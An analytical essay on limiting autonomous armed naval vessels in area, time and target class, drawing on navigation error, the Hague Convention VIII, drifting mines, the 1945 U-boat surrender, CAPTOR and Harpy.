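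It would be safer to keep the permitted area as it was at launch than to let it expand with the area of uncertainty, because the software would extend it into water that nobody had checked for other ships. The search area could still grow, but the weapon could attack only where the two areas overlap, so it could not attack a target that had left the permitted area.

### The *Jagvivek* accident

A closed area can fail to protect other ships even when the missile flies for only a few minutes. On 12 December 1988, a fighter from the US aircraft carrier *Constellation* fired a Harpoon, a shorter-range anti-ship missile, at a target ship during an exercise off Hawaii. The missile, which carried no explosive, instead homed on the *Jagvivek*, a 550-foot Indian freighter, and killed a crew member, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*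 (1988).

The Navy had announced four days earlier that it would be using the missile range, an area of several thousand square miles. It also broadcast warnings by radio, and a spokesman said checking the area for ships and aircraft before firing was standard practice. The Navy said the freighter had entered restricted waters. Its captain said he had followed a course the missile range gave him, and that the range told him he was clear of the area 40 minutes before the missile struck. These accounts date from the two days after the accident, before any inquiry had reported, and do not settle who was right.

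The target's movement had little to do with the missile guiding on the freighter. At the speed and nominal range that the Navy gave, a Harpoon's flight lasts less than six minutes, in which a 15-knot ship covers about 1.4 nautical miles. The Navy said the aircraft had fired close enough to the freighter's path for the missile to guide on her. After launch, a Harpoon needs no further input from the aircraft; it switches on its radar near the target and locks on to what it detects.

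If the Navy was right about the freighter's position, she was inside the range, and a software boundary around it would not have saved her. If the captain was right about the radio message, the people running the range had wrongly told him he was safe. Either way, the accident happened in peacetime, despite published warnings and radio contact between the range and the freighter. The armed vessel in the example would have none of these protections in its unannounced square.

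### Where the vessel is

The area limit also depends on an accurate position for the vessel. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites, usually to within about 10 metres. That error is negligible in a 20-mile square. But the signals are very weak by the time they reach the sea, and an enemy can drown them out or imitate them.

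Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, which the software can detect. Spoofing, the broadcast of false satellite signals, gives it a wrong position that may look normal. Both can happen far from any battle. In May 2025, the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea, and analysts of ship-tracking data blamed interference with its satellite navigation. During the war between Israel and Iran the following month, interference affected hundreds of ships a day in and around the Strait of Hormuz. Merchant crews can check the displayed position against the radar and the coastline. An uncrewed vessel needs equipment and software to do the same, and far out at sea there may be no coastline to check against.

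The usual backup is inertial navigation. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure every change in the vessel's speed and direction, and a computer uses these changes to calculate its position from a known starting point. The system needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it. But small measurement errors add up, and the calculated position slowly drifts from the true one.

Sonar can measure a vessel's speed over the seabed from the change in pitch of the returning echoes (the Doppler effect). The error in the position estimated from this speed grows mainly with the distance travelled. The method works only within sonar range of the bottom, so surface vessels cannot use it in deep water.

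The table compares these methods over the example's 72-hour patrol at an assumed 5 knots, with no position corrections. The error rates are also assumed, using round numbers of roughly the size that navigation textbooks give. Actual inertial errors do not grow at a constant rate.

| Method | Assumed error | Error after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation, without interference | 10 metres at any time | 10 metres |
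| Inertial, aircraft grade | 1 nautical mile per hour | 72 nautical miles |
| Inertial, high-grade marine | 1 nautical mile per day | 3 nautical miles |
| Doppler sonar on the seabed | 0.5% of distance travelled | 1.8 nautical miles |

With the aircraft-grade unit, the vessel could be well outside the square within the first day. The better unit might keep the area limit usable throughout the patrol, but its price is hard to reconcile with the idea of cheap, expendable craft.

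Inertial navigation also helps to detect spoofing. If the satellite position jumps 10 miles in a minute, the software can reject it, because no vessel moves that fast. But a patient enemy could shift the position gradually. Suppose the software accepts any disagreement between the satellite and inertial positions that inertial drift could explain, which is 1 nautical mile per hour for an aircraft-grade unit. False signals that shift the position by 0.9 nautical miles per hour would pass that test and put the vessel 3 nautical miles off in 3 hours and 20 minutes. A more accurate inertial unit would allow the software to detect slower shifts.

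An underwater vehicle can also match the shape of the seabed against a stored chart. The land-attack Tomahawk used the same method over land, because its inertial error became significant on flights of two to four hours. The missile measured the rise and fall of the ground with a radar altimeter, found the best fit on a stored contour map and corrected its position. Hatch and colleagues describe failures on one map during trials in New England from 1973. The contractor had estimated the chance of a wrong match at four in a million, but a mathematician at the laboratory estimated it at about 50%, because some stretches of the terrain resembled others. The system calculated the wrong position seven times over 15 flights.

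The developers learned to choose their maps more carefully, and the system came to require at least two fixes to agree before it corrected the missile's position. Long stretches of flat mud or sand would pose the same problem on the seabed, and planners may also have poor charts of the water they most want to use. A false match can be worse than no match, since it may replace a roughly correct position with a wrong one and lead the computer to underestimate the error.

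### What a safety margin costs

The obvious remedy is to keep attacks away from the edges. If the software may attack only targets that appear to be at least 3 nautical miles inside every edge of the 20-mile square, the usable area is a 14-mile square, which covers 196 of the 400 square nautical miles, or 49%. For a margin m and a square of side L, the usable share is (1 − 2m/L)².

Three nautical miles is not especially cautious. Suppose the order requires the point of impact to be inside the square, and the vessel fires a 45-knot torpedo at a ship 5 nautical miles away. Assume further that

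- the vessel's own position is off by 1 nautical mile,
- a 2-degree error in the bearing misplaces the ship by about 0.2 nautical miles, and
- the ship moves at 15 knots while the torpedo is running, covering 1.7 nautical miles in just under seven minutes.

Added together, these come to 2.9 nautical miles. A smaller margin is reasonable if the errors are random, because they will rarely all point the same way, but an enemy who is spoofing the satellite signals can choose the direction.

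Small areas lose the largest share to the margin. On a square 10 nautical miles on a side, the same 3-mile margin leaves only 16% of the area open to attack. Around a no-attack sub-area, the margin enlarges the closed water. A protected circle with a radius of 2 nautical miles grows to a radius of 5, and takes up about a fifth of the 20-mile square instead of 3%.

A fixed margin also stops being enough once the position error exceeds it. The software could instead widen the margin as the estimated error grows. With the aircraft-grade inertial unit and no satellite signal, the permitted square would lose 2 nautical miles of width every hour and disappear after ten hours. The commander would get at most ten of the 72 hours authorized, but the vessel would stop attacking before it lost track of the boundary. This works only if the software estimates its position error accurately, which spoofing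 and false seabed matches can both prevent.

No margin, fixed or growing, protects a ferry in the middle of the square.

### Drift

A vessel whose engine fails drifts with the wind and water. A steady current of 2 knots, for example, would carry it from the centre of the square to the nearest edge in five hours. If it broke down at the start of the 72-hour patrol, it could be 144 nautical miles away by the end. Tidal streams are less dangerous over days because they reverse, but one that peaks at 3 knots can carry a vessel nearly 12 nautical miles before it turns. A vessel that broke down at the centre could therefore cross the edge and come back with every tide.

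The area limit still holds if the navigation system works, because the software calculates that the vessel is outside the square and blocks any attack. The danger arises when the vessel has lost its satellite signal and relies on a compass and a log, which measures speed through the water. A drifting vessel moves with the water, so the log reads zero and the computer keeps the calculated position at the centre of the square. After 15 hours the vessel would be 30 nautical miles from the centre and 20 beyond the edge, but the software would treat a ship alongside it as being in the middle of the authorized area.

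An inertial unit would measure the movement, within its margin of error, and the software could compare that measurement with the log. A simpler rule is to stop all attacks when the propulsion fails. An enemy could then disarm the vessel by damaging its engine, but a drifting vessel is unlikely to stay where the commander needs it for long.

An anchor is better still where the water is shallow enough, and CAPTOR's anchor kept the mine in place without navigation. Software rules also need electrical power. If the batteries die, the vessel can no longer select a target, but its warhead may still explode when a passing ship strikes the hull, depending on the fuze design.

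## What does a time limit stop, and what happens when it expires?

The 72-hour limit in the example ends only the vessel's permission to attack. The vessel may keep running for weeks after that, and its explosives may stay dangerous for years.

### Permission, endurance and the warhead

People use "time limit" for three different periods:

- Permission is the period in which the software may start an attack. In the example it opens when the vessel reaches the square, 40 hours after leaving port, and closes at hour 112.
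- Endurance is how long the vessel can keep moving and sensing, which for a craft like Sea Hunter is up to 70 days.
- The warhead's dangerous life lasts until something makes the explosive harmless. If nothing does, that can take decades.

The difference also affects when an attack legally ends. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) considers the view that an attack lasts as long as it directly endangers people or objects. On that view, the attack could end when the weapon is deactivated, destroys itself, runs out of munitions or stops searching for targets. An expired permission would stop the search, but a live warhead drifting through a shipping lane would still endanger people, so the attack arguably would not have ended.

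The order also has to specify whether the time limit applies to firing the weapon or to hitting the target. A 45-knot torpedo takes nearly seven minutes to reach a ship 5 nautical miles away. If a ceasefire takes effect at 08:00 and no weapon may strike after that, the vessel has to fire its last torpedo by about 07:53.

A machine out of contact can enforce a time limit much more reliably than an area limit. A quartz clock that gains or loses a second a day would be about five seconds out at hour 112, while the vessel's calculated position could be wrong by miles. The main danger is that, if the vessel sets its clock from satellite signals, an enemy could fake them and change the time as well as the position. Moving the clock forward would end the permission early, which is safe for shipping, but moving it back would extend the permission, so the software should refuse any backward correction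 of more than a few seconds.

### What the vessel does at hour 112

The vessel needs a fallback action for the moment its permission ends. The table compares four of them.

| Action | Risk to shipping | Risk of capture | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to port | Collision on a 40-hour passage; explosion in harbour if the warhead is still live | Moderate, since the route home may be predictable | Fuel for 400 nautical miles, but the owner can reuse the vessel |
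| Disarm and wait | Collision; passing crews cannot see that it is harmless | High | A recovery trip |
| Sink | Low in deep water; a wreck with explosives aboard in shallow water | Low in deep water | The whole vessel |
| Self-destruct | Blast and debris; a live warhead if the mechanism fails | Lowest | The whole vessel |

When the time limit expires, returning to base is the cheapest option if the vessel survives, but it should disarm first to reduce the risk of an explosion in port. On 5 June 2026, a Ukrainian sea drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța after Russian jamming had driven it off course, according to InternetUA's *Туреччина, Болгарія та Румунія розширять протимінний захист в Чорному морі* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

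A vessel that waits at sea is easy to capture. In December 2016, Chinese forces seized an American underwater drone 50 nautical miles off the Philippines, even though the US government ship operating it was in the area. Schmitt and Goddard report that China returned the drone five days later. That drone collected data on salinity and water temperature, and the two countries were at peace. In wartime, an enemy that captured an armed vessel would keep it and could study its target profile.

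Sinking the vessel may not prevent that in shallow water. Recreational divers have explored the wreck of the German submarine U-853, which lies 127 feet deep off Rhode Island, and brought up a body in 1960.

What should happen at expiry also depends on the vessel's price. Schmitt and Goddard put the cost of Sea Hunter at $23 million, which is cheap for a warship but too much to throw away after every 72-hour patrol. The owner of a small drone boat could more easily accept the loss. The vessel in the example could reasonably disarm, then head for home, and sink itself in deep water if it cannot get there.

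A disarmed vessel could also make itself visible so that other ships could avoid it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic* describes how, when Germany surrendered in May 1945, a British admiral ordered German submarines at sea to surface and fly a black flag or pennant. A disarmed vessel could use a light or radio beacon instead, but this would also help anyone who wanted to capture it.

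### The Hague rules of 1907

Governments first dealt with weapons that outlast their operators' control in Hague Convention VIII of 1907. It covers automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and has one rule on torpedoes. Article 1, in the text published by the US State Department, contains three prohibitions:

- States may not lay unanchored contact mines unless these disarm themselves within an hour of the moment when whoever laid them "ceases to control them".
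- They may not lay anchored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose.
- They may not use torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

The hour starts when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. UNIDIR summarizes the rule as an hour from deployment, which is nearly the same for a mine that a crew drops over the side. But the operator of a vessel with a radio link can keep control of it for days after deployment.

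The convention does not cover armed vessels that steer themselves, but if the one-hour rule applied to the vessel in the example, the mission would be impossible. The vessel loses contact 30 hours after leaving port, so it would have to be harmless by hour 31, nine hours before it reached the square.

The convention sets no deadline for anchored mines. States need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. If nobody is watching the mines, the state must announce the danger zone as soon as military needs permit. The stricter limit on drifting mines makes sense if movement was the main worry. A mine drifting at 2 knots travels 2 nautical miles in its permitted hour, while an anchored mine stays where its owner can chart it.

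The armed vessel relies on navigation to stay in place, as a mine relies on its anchor. An equivalent of the rule on broken moorings would therefore require the vessel to disarm once it can no longer determine its position.

The convention has large gaps. States without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible" (Article 6), and the rules apply only if every warring state is a party (Article 7). According to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention also doesn't cover influence mines, which a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure can set off without contact. The article still concludes that the convention has shaped customary law on sea mines. For example, the San Remo Manual extends the one-hour rule to all free-floating mines.

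### Self-neutralization and its failures

A self-neutralization mechanism makes a weapon harmless without outside action. In an anchored mine, it can be a switch that the pull of the mooring cable holds closed. If the cable breaks, the switch opens and disconnects the firing circuit. Other mines use a clock that disconnects the circuit, drains the battery or floods the case at a set time.

An influence mine needs electricity to detect a ship, so even if its clock fails, it will stop working when its battery runs down. Many contact mines have no such backup and can stay dangerous for decades. Each of their horns holds a glass tube of acid, and when a ship breaks the tube, the acid activates a small battery that fires the charge.

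Corrosion or marine growth can jam a switch. Broken chain hanging under the mine may pull hard enough to keep the switch closed. A clock can stop, and a state may never have fitted a mechanism.

Land-mine law shows what a reliability standard could look like. A 1996 protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets one for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. In a field of 80 mines, that would leave up to eight live ones after a month and probably none after four months. The four-month estimate assumes that the backup still works when the main mechanism fails, but seawater could damage both. The protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines at sea.

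On 3 June 2026, Romania's navy detonated a Russian-type anti-landing mine that had drifted onto a Black Sea beach. The Straits Times' *Romania defuses stray mine found on its Black Sea shore* reports that countries around the sea had found and destroyed 156 drifting mines since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. BlackSeaNews' *У Чорному морі з початку війни знешкоджено понад 160 хв* gives a total of 161 by October. These totals do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other mines sank as intended, and some of those found may already have been harmless.

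Navies clearing mines now also find drones. A NATO mine-clearing group found no mines during a mission in the Black Sea in November 2026, but its divers destroyed several drones, according to Fakti.bg's *Several drones destroyed during NATO mission in the Black Sea*. The group's commander did not specify where the drones came from.

Mines can keep obstructing shipping after fighting pauses, as they did in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran mined the strait after the United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026. After the ceasefire in April, US officials said that Iran could neither find all of its mines nor remove them (The Indian Express' *Iran’s untraced mines in Strait of Hormuz*). Iran may not have recorded every position, and some mines may have drifted (The Indian Express' *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz*). In June, the UN's shipping agency estimated that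 about 80 mines lay in the strait's historic shipping lanes (gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*, 2026).

US Central Command announced in late August that the transit routes through the Strait of Hormuz were clear of mines, after four and a half months of work. Kazianis (2026), in *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*, notes that the claim covered only those routes, although President Trump spoke of the whole strait. In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still claiming daily that ships had hit mines. Naval experts doubted these claims, but Stickings and Watkins (2026), in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*, argue that fear of mines helped Iran control the strait.

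Self-neutralization is of limited use because ships' crews cannot see whether a mine has disarmed. Even if every mine in a strait disarmed on schedule, crews would have to trust the state that laid them or wait for someone to search the water. The same would apply to a group of armed vessels whose permission had expired.

### How permission goes stale

A weapon may still be able to act on its permission to attack after the reasons for that permission have disappeared. A ceasefire or surrender, for example, removes the reason for attacking anything. If one takes effect at a random moment during the vessel's 72 hours in the square, the vessel will have an average of 36 hours of permission left. A shorter time limit reduces that average proportionally.

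A time limit helps little, however, when a neutral ship arrives. The commander may still want the vessel to attack landing ships, but may have authorized the patrol on the assumption that no ferry would be nearby. A 15-knot ship can cross the whole square in 80 minutes, so a time limit short enough to keep the commander's information current would leave the vessel hardly worth sending.

A vessel's orders can become out of date because permission to attack has been withdrawn or because it has been restored. Within hours of the ceasefire in April 2026, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again in response to Israeli strikes on Lebanon. A vessel that checked for messages once a day could have missed both the ceasefire and its partial collapse. If it had received word of the ceasefire and sunk itself, its owner could not have used it after the ceasefire partly collapsed.

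### U-boats out of contact, May 1945

A recall that depends on radio can fail, as one did at the end of the Second World War in Europe. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who became Germany's head of state after Hitler's suicide, ordered all U-boats to cease hostilities at 3.14 p.m. on 4 May 1945. According to Britain's official naval history, quoted in Hoheisel-Huxmann's *Der Fronteinsatz des Ubootes U 2511* (2000), 45 U-boats were in the Atlantic at the time. Many never received the order, some ignored it, and only eight obeyed at once.

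At 5.40 p.m. on 5 May, more than a day after the broadcast, U-853 torpedoed the American coal ship *Black Point* off the coast of Rhode Island and killed 12 men. American ships then sank U-853, killing everyone aboard, so nobody could ask its commander, Helmut Frömsdorf, whether he knew of the broadcast.

NOAA's *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island's Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar* leaves open whether U-853's commander missed the order or ignored it. The Naval History and Heritage Command thinks it more likely that he never received it. Hamilton makes the fullest case for this view in *A Re-evaluation of U-853's Final War Patrol*. U-853 had a snorkel, an air mast that let it run its diesel engines and charge its batteries under water. Long snorkel cruises damaged radio aerials, as the German submarine command had warned crews the previous November, and reception worsened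 with depth. Hamilton also argues that attacking close to shore was standard practice by then, so the attack is not evidence that a reckless young officer was defying orders. His evidence makes it plausible that U-853 missed the order, but he cannot prove it without the boat's war diary.

On 7 May, U-2336 sank the last ships lost in the U-boat campaign, in the Firth of Forth in Scotland. PBS's *U-2336* names the boat's commander as Emil Klusmeier and records that it surrendered a week later. It does not show whether he knew of the order, but Karl Jobst, who commanded another boat of the same small, advanced type in the area that week, wrote an account.

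Jobst's boat, U-2326, left Norway about 14 hours before Dönitz's broadcast. His report, in U-boat Archive's *Rough Report of U-2326's Operation from 19th/27th April*, describes radio reception as almost impossible under water and on the surface. On the morning of 9 May, after the surrender had taken effect, a small escort ship passed about 200 metres from his boat. The only reason he did not attack was that the ship was too close to fire at.

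Shortly after midnight on 10 May, he heard on Norwegian radio that Germany had surrendered. Two hours later he met a large convoy. Unsure whether the broadcast was true, he held his fire. His first complete orders arrived on the night of 11–12 May, a week after the original message.

Jobst's account makes it easier to believe that Klusmeier had heard nothing, although reception could differ between boats. Jobst acted on an unconfirmed news report because he understood what it would mean if it were true. The armed vessel in the example could not do that. Software that accepted only coded orders from its own headquarters would have treated the convoy as a target.

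A fixed expiry could have stopped U-853, but Germany would have had to set it without knowing when the war would end. The boat left Norway on 23 February. A 60-day permission to attack would have expired on 24 April, 11 days before the boat attacked *Black Point*. The boat needed weeks to reach the American coast, so a much shorter limit would have left it little time to fight there.

### Lapse or persist

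A commander can make permission to attack expire unless someone renews it, but an enemy can then disarm the whole force by jamming the renewals. If permission instead lasts until someone cancels it, jamming can block the cancellation.

An enemy is more likely to block a renewal than a recall. During the fighting, an invader has a strong reason to jam renewals, to protect its landing ships. After a ceasefire, it has much less reason to block a recall, since its own ships would be the targets. It might still leave its jammers running for other purposes, or hope that the vessel will sink a neutral ship and embarrass the vessel's owner. But a recall can fail even if both sides want it to succeed. In 1945, the known problems were poor aerials and boats under water.

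This makes a purely persistent permission hard to defend for a vessel that can operate for 70 days. The permission in the example is a compromise, since it persists only until hour 112. A commander who wants a stricter limit can also require renewals before then.

An enemy could try to forge a renewal, or record a genuine one and send it again later. A digital signature and a date can prevent both. If the vessel carries only the key for checking signatures, capturing it will not let the enemy sign new messages. Recall messages need the same protection, although accepting a false one is less serious for bystanders because it wastes a mission rather than risking an attack after a ceasefire, as a false renewal could.

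A renewal also means little if a computer sends it automatically, because the signal shows that the radio works but nobody has checked whether the patrol still makes sense. The 2021 study by Boulanin and colleagues suggests that new instructions, such as a changed target profile, may start a new attack that needs a fresh legal assessment. It does not settle whether a renewal without new instructions would do the same. A careful commander would have someone check the latest information on shipping in the square before sending a renewal.

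### Contact windows and short attack periods

With scheduled contact windows, the vessel listens for orders at fixed times and otherwise stays silent. Listening does not reveal its position the way transmitting would, but headquarters cannot tell whether the vessel heard the message. If its permission must be renewed, the commander has to decide how many windows the vessel may miss before that permission expires.

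Suppose the vessel has contact when it arrives in the square, then listens every 12 hours, and each listening window fails one time in five for ordinary reasons such as bad weather. The vessel must get through five windows to complete 72 hours. The failure rate is an assumption, and the table treats failures as independent.

| Rule | Longest it may attack after its last contact | Chance of keeping permission for all 72 hours |
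|---|---|---|
| Permission lapses at the first missed window | 12 hours | 33% |
| Permission lapses after two missed windows in a row | 24 hours | 87% |
| Permission persists until the fixed expiry | 72 hours | 100% |

Ignoring one missed window makes the vessel much more useful but doubles the time it may act on old information. If one window is jammed, the next is more likely to be jammed too, and an enemy that can jam the square for a day will defeat either of the first two rules. The commander could reduce the effect by varying the window times, or by having the vessel pause its attacks after a missed window and resume if the next message gets through.

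The notice given before a ceasefire is a useful guide to how often the vessel should listen for orders. Dönitz's order took effect at 8 a.m. on 5 May, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, so boats had at most about 17 hours' notice. A vessel listening every 12 hours would have had at least one chance to hear an order sent 17 hours ahead, while one listening once a day might have had none. Even a suitable schedule does not guarantee reception. U-853 probably ran on its snorkel for about an hour each night, by Hamilton's reconstruction, and its crew may still have heard nothing they could understand.

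Short attack periods are another compromise. A vessel could wait near a likely landing area for 30 days with its warhead disarmed, and have permission to attack for only six hours at a time. If a signed message starts each period, the permission expires without a recall message. But an invader would probably jam communications hardest on the day of the landing, when the commander most needs to send the signed message.

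The commander could instead program the attack periods into the vessel before launch, perhaps choosing days when tides favour a landing. The periods would then start even if the vessel's communications were jammed. They would also start after a ceasefire, unless the vessel received a cancellation. A six-hour attack period on day 25 would still depend on a decision made 25 days earlier.

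## How can a class of targets be defined for a machine?

The armed vessel in the example may attack only amphibious landing ships, and only inside its square until its permission expires. A naval officer could apply that order to an unfamiliar ship, because the officer knows what landing ships are for. The vessel's software can only compare sensor readings with stored values, so people have to express the order as such values before launch, and some of what the commander meant is lost in the process.

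### From an order to sensor readings

Richard Moyes describes how a class of targets is defined for a machine in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. When a gun crew fires, a person has judged that the target is at a certain place at a certain time. An autonomous weapon instead applies force to whatever matches its target profile, which represents a type of target. Moyes's simplest example is the anti-personnel landmine. Its designers intend it for enemy soldiers, but if its only sensor is a spring, the profile may be any weight above 10 kilograms, which also fits a child or a goat. An anti-vehicle mine has a higher threshold, 150 kilograms in his illustration, which rules out most people but not a tractor.

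For the armed vessel, the work would go roughly like this:

1. The commander's staff decide what "landing ship" includes. Small landing craft and hovercraft also put troops ashore, and the order may or may not cover them.
2. Engineers choose features of those ships that the vessel's sensors can measure.
3. They set a range for each feature and a rule for combining them.
4. Testers try the profile on ships inside the class and on ships outside it.
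5. The commander learns which ships will fit the profile, including those that nobody wants to attack.

Suppose the finished profile requires a length of 100 to 220 metres, a speed of at least 8 knots and an outline with a vehicle ramp. The table compares five ships with this profile. All figures are invented.

| Ship | Length | Speed | Visible ramp | Fits the profile? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
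| Landing ship at sea | 120 metres | 15 knots | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Car ferry with passengers | 150 metres | 18 knots | Yes | Yes | Wrongful engagement |
| Landing ship unloading at a beach | 120 metres | 0 knots | Yes | No | Missed target |
| Landing ship with netting over its ramp | 120 metres | 15 knots | No | No | Missed target |
| Container ship | 300 metres | 18 knots | No | No | Correct |

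The ferry fits the definition because car ferries, like landing ships, have ramps and large decks for loading vehicles quickly. Removing the speed condition would let the vessel attack the landing ship at the beach, but it would also expose every ferry in harbour to attack.

Narrowing the profile can exclude the intended target and still admit some civilian ships. If the engineers limit the permitted length to between 115 and 125 metres, the 150-metre ferry no longer fits. But if the sensor can be wrong by 10% either way, a 120-metre landing ship may measure anything from 108 to 132 metres. If all those readings are equally likely, the landing ship will fall outside the profile 58% of the time. A 130-metre ferry could still measure 120 metres and fit.

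Designers of naval mines have long had to choose how broadly to define a target. German acoustic mines laid in the Thames Estuary in October 1940 had a broad setting, which any passing ship's propeller could trigger, and a narrow one for the propellers of large ships. The narrow setting saved the mine for a more valuable target, but a large merchant ship could trigger it as well as a warship. A ship can also change the signal that a mine detects. Some mines sense the change in water pressure as a ship passes, and FAS's *Introduction to Naval Weapons Engineering* notes that this effect grows with the ship's speed, so a captain can make the ship harder to detect by slowing down.

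Moyes expects very few false matches from a profile built on the recorded sounds of individual enemy ships. A cruder profile can still be acceptable, but the commander needs tighter control over where the weapon operates. He gives the example of a weapon that targets the heat of vehicle engines in general, whose chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. At sea, if one landing ship and four ferries all fit the profile and each is equally likely to appear first, a vessel with a single shot has a one-in-five chance of hitting the landing ship. Limiting the area to waters with few civilian ships can therefore partly make up for a crude profile, as it did with the convoy far out at sea.

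Moyes argues that commanders need to know what will trigger an attack, though not every threshold, and this depends on honest testing. He says it would be wrong to test the engine-heat weapon only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it attacks only armoured vehicles. A trial using only landing ships would have the same flaw, because it could measure how many landing ships the profile misses but could not reveal any false matches.

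Machine learning makes testing harder. A ship-recognition model learns from labelled images, and its engineers may be unable to tell which features produce a match. Article 36 points out that the model may wrongly match an object that a person would see no resemblance in. A high score on images like those in training is therefore weak evidence that the model can handle a wet lens, a low sun, an unfamiliar angle or a ferry newly painted grey. The navy would have to test the model in the waters and weather where it plans to send the vessel, on the civilian ships that sail there. If the model kept learning after launch, even those tests would no longer be valid, because the target profile in use would differ from the one the commander approved. Moyes suggests prohibiting profiles that change during use, though he accepts that people may change them between uses.

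### CAPTOR

CAPTOR, the anchored mine that released a homing torpedo, had a much easier class to recognize. The US Navy designed it in the 1970s to attack the fast, deep-running submarines of the day, according to the National Research Council's *U.S. Naval Mines and Mining* (2001). The mine recognized them by sound. Military Periscope, a defence reference service, lists among the mine's parts a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, the patterns of noise that a vessel's machinery, propeller and hull make in the water.

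*Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974), a US Navy patent, describes how a mine of this kind could work. The mine listens passively until it detects a possible target, then sends out a sonar pulse to classify it. If the result fits, the casing opens and releases the torpedo. The patent does not name CAPTOR, and *Mk 60 CAPTOR mine*, a page from a US Navy patrol squadron's association (VP-4 Association), mentions only passive sonar before the release.

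Either way, the torpedo must then find the submarine with its own sensors, so the weapon uses two profiles, one after the other. The squadron association lists the torpedo's range as 8,000 yards, or about 4 nautical miles, at 28 knots or more. It can therefore run for more than eight minutes and reach any point in a circle of about 50 square nautical miles. If a second submarine is in that circle, the torpedo may home on it instead of the one the mine classified.

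According to the same page, CAPTOR ignored surface craft and the signatures of friendly submarines. Ignoring surface craft is plausible, since no surface ship's hull reaches 50 metres down and a torpedo can have a minimum attack depth. Ignoring friendly submarines is harder, because a damaged propeller or a change of speed alters a submarine's noise. A squadron association's page is also not strong evidence of how well secret software worked.

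If the library lists enemy signatures and the mine attacks only those, the mine spares a neutral submarine that nobody has recorded. If the library lists friendly signatures and the mine attacks every other submarine, the unrecorded neutral submarine is a target. The public descriptions are compatible with both designs. For bystanders, a list of what to attack is much safer than a list of what to spare, because a gap in it leads to a missed target instead of a wrongful engagement.

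A submarine could probably best evade CAPTOR by being quiet. A diesel-electric submarine running on its batteries makes little noise, and a mine designed for fast submarines might not detect it. By 2001 the National Research Council considered the mine obsolescent, and the Navy was withdrawing most of its stock. The Navy had developed a new sensor that could be programmed to respond to quiet diesel-electric submarines and other emerging threats, but it was for a different family of mines, and the Navy was not buying it. When the objects in a target class change, the profile gradually stops fitting them, even if the class keeps its name.

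CAPTOR's target class was manageable mainly because the mine lay deep under water, where hardly any civilian vessels travel. Most large, noisy, submerged objects are submarines, and nearly all submarines are warships, so the main risk was attacking the wrong navy's submarine. But The Submarine Review gives a price of about $350,000 in 1985 and says that the cost and the narrow mission confined CAPTOR to a few regions. The armed vessel, by contrast, has to find its landing ships on the surface, where nearly all other vessels also travel.

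### Harpy

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. According to a description quoted by Jensen (2020) in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a later version, the Harpy NG, circles for up to nine hours over an area that a person has designated and strikes targets that match set parameters. The target class is enemy radar systems, and the weapon uses radio emissions as a proxy for it. Each type of radar transmits at particular frequencies and in a particular pulse pattern, which a receiver can compare with stored values.

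A target profile can be based on emissions. An air-defence radar transmits signals that ferries and fishing boats have no reason to transmit, and a munition can detect them from far away in darkness or fog. But the signal identifies the type of equipment, not its owner, so a neutral navy's ships may fit the profile if they carry the same radar as the enemy's. The signal also does not show what is near the radar. A munition relying on it could correctly find an air-defence radar on the edge of a village but could not account for the harm an attack would do to the village.

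The target can escape by switching its radar off. This may still help the attacker, because a silent radar cannot guide missiles against aircraft, and a munition with hours of fuel can wait for the crew to switch the radar on again. An enemy can also set up a cheap transmitter that imitates the radar and draws the munition away.

Switching off radars is a more serious problem for the profile at sea. A warship can shut down its military radars and navigate with a commercial set, as merchant ships do. If engineers add commercial navigation radars to the profile, it will fit most of the merchant ships in the area. Requiring a military radar signal as well as the right length and outline would protect ferries much better than any of these features alone, but a landing ship that kept its military radars off would pass unharmed. A commander might accept that, since the landing ship would also have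 less warning of an air attack.

### Military by nature and military by use

The law of armed conflict recognizes four ways in which an object can contribute to military action and so become a military objective:

- Nature: the object is inherently military, such as a warship.
- Use: armed forces are using it now, such as a ferry with troops aboard.
- Purpose: they intend to use it later, such as a ferry that a navy has chartered for next week's landing.
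- Location: the place itself matters, such as a channel that an invasion fleet must pass through.

Attacking the object must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A sensor may be able to recognize a ship's nature, because most of the evidence is in how the ship is built. Its use and purpose may not be visible from the outside. A profile that matches a ferry carrying soldiers will also match it the next day, when it carries passengers. Purpose is even harder to recognize than use, because before the troops board, the only evidence may be a charter contract.

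The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, carries a "significantly lower risk" that the object will turn out to be civilian at the moment of the strike. It contrasts these objects with a bus that carries military personnel for a time and returns to purely civilian use before the weapon hits it. The ICRC submitted the paper in August, before the final session of the group, which negotiates on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

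The ICRC therefore asked states to restore a clause that would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. The May and December 2025 versions of the text had contained such a clause, but the July 2026 draft report left it out. The ICRC said this omission, together with the lack of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, significantly undermined the text. It still considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, which suggests it did not want to lose the rest of the text over these two points.

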